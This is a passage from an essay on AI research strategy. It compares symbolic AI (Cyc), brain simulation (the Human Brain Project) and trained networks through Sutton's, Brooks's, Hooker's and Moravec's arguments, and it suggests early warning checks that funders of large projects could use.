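- **Build a small, checked knowledge base.** A language model could write 10,000 rules for a subject in which people need to trace every answer, such as eligibility for clinical trials. At a minute per rule, experts could check them all in about a month.

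I would start with the fly or the standard test. An extra $5 million is a tenth of the estimated yearly wages in brain emulation but negligible next to spending on trained networks.

### Three lessons people draw

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs by reward), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge. He wrote that building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he recommends two general methods, search and learning.

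Cyc fits this lesson well. The Human Brain Project shows why the words "search and learning" matter. A brain simulation can also use almost unlimited computing, but Markram's team was trying to copy the details of a brain rather than write a program that would discover what it needed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson*, also from 2019, that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. The ImageNet winner was a convolutional network, whose design builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. People also chose and labelled the training examples. Cyc's experience with search supports Brooks, because ruling out useless steps helped far more than a faster computer could.

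Sutton's lesson would also have been hard to use in 1984. Learning was the right long-term choice, but the computing it needed was decades away. Funders couldn't have used the lesson to decide when to switch, because it is only about what works eventually. The best way to follow his advice then would have been to pay a few researchers to improve learning methods on small problems.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out the essentials of how to train them decades before 2012, but the method ran slowly on ordinary processors. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, a group led by Stanford researchers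 trained a network of the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

Current figures also support her, since training runs use 30 to 50 times as much of a chip's peak speed as brain simulations do. A funder who compares the two routes by the FLOP they need therefore underestimates the cost of brain simulation relative to training by the same factor.

One answer to Hooker is that hardware is partly a choice, since companies design chips for ideas that look promising. The losing routes also had hardware designed for them. Companies sold special computers for Lisp, the programming language that most American researchers used for symbolic AI, and Japan built the Fifth Generation machines. The Human Brain Project supported the brain-inspired hardware SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. None of these efforts produced general AI, so poor hardware can't fully explain why these routes lost.

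Hooker points out that a new chip typically costs tens of millions of dollars and takes two or three years to develop. That is a small addition to a $20 billion brain simulation, but it could end a $5 million project. A small team with an unusual idea should therefore check early whether it runs well on existing chips.

Moravec expected perception to lead and bet on robots that see and move. That looks like an excellent forecast for 2012, when trained networks had their breakthrough in recognising images. He had also noticed by 1991 that the programs that worked in vision and speech relied on massive numerical calculation, as trained networks do.

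But he listed neural networks among the fads of the 1980s. He also wrongly expected the first general-purpose robots, in 2000 to 2010, to come before humanlike reasoning, in 2030 to 2040. Language models now prove theorems, while no robot can do most household chores. The best objection to his view is that people had already written down much of what they learned by seeing and moving, so a network could learn it from text without a body.

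Moravec's funding advice has held up better. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he wanted each generation of robots to earn enough to fund the next, so that nobody would have to finance all the work in advance. Companies now do this with language models. Neither Cyc in its first decade nor the Human Brain Project had to support itself with earnings.

### Warning signs

Cyc and the Human Brain Project went wrong in similar ways, and people could have seen the signs within a few years.

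| Error | Cyc | Human Brain Project | Early check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target keeps growing or changing | From 250,000 rules to over 100 million sentences in about five years | From simulating a brain to providing services for researchers | Recalculate the finishing date every year |
| Builders measure parts, not abilities | Number of assertions | Publications, datasets and users | Set a test of ability before starting |
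| Builders count one cost while another limits the work | Hours of typing, when nobody knew what knowledge was missing | Speed of supercomputers, when nobody had the wiring | Ask whether the project could finish if the counted resource were free |

Builders learn as they work, so a revised estimate is not in itself a bad sign. It becomes one when the remaining work grows faster than the staff can finish it. Around 1989, after five years of work, Cyc had about a million assertions. At that pace, reaching 100 million would have taken roughly another 500 years. The staff expected to speed up, so the funder could have asked how much faster they had to be by the following year and stopped funding the project if they fell far short.

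Pipa and colleagues report that the Human Brain Project exceeded nine of its fifteen performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using or contributing to EBRAINS. These are sensible measures for a research service, but they don't measure whether a simulation is getting closer to a working brain. Markram himself had proposed a better test in 2012, which was to connect the simulated brain to a simulated body and see whether it could learn skills. The project could have tried this first with a small animal and reported the result each year.

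Markram could not have simulated a real human brain in 2013 even with a free supercomputer of any size, so an estimate of computing cost would have missed another obstacle. Checking for such obstacles takes a few minutes and should come before any detailed estimate of FLOP.

The same checks apply to trained networks. Their builders can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve text prediction, but text prediction is only a component of an ability. A better test is whether the model can do a complete job to the standard an employer expects, which none of the six models in Epoch AI's office trial did. If the share of such jobs a model can do stops rising while training compute keeps growing, the limit is probably something other than computing, and a funder should identify it before paying for a larger run.
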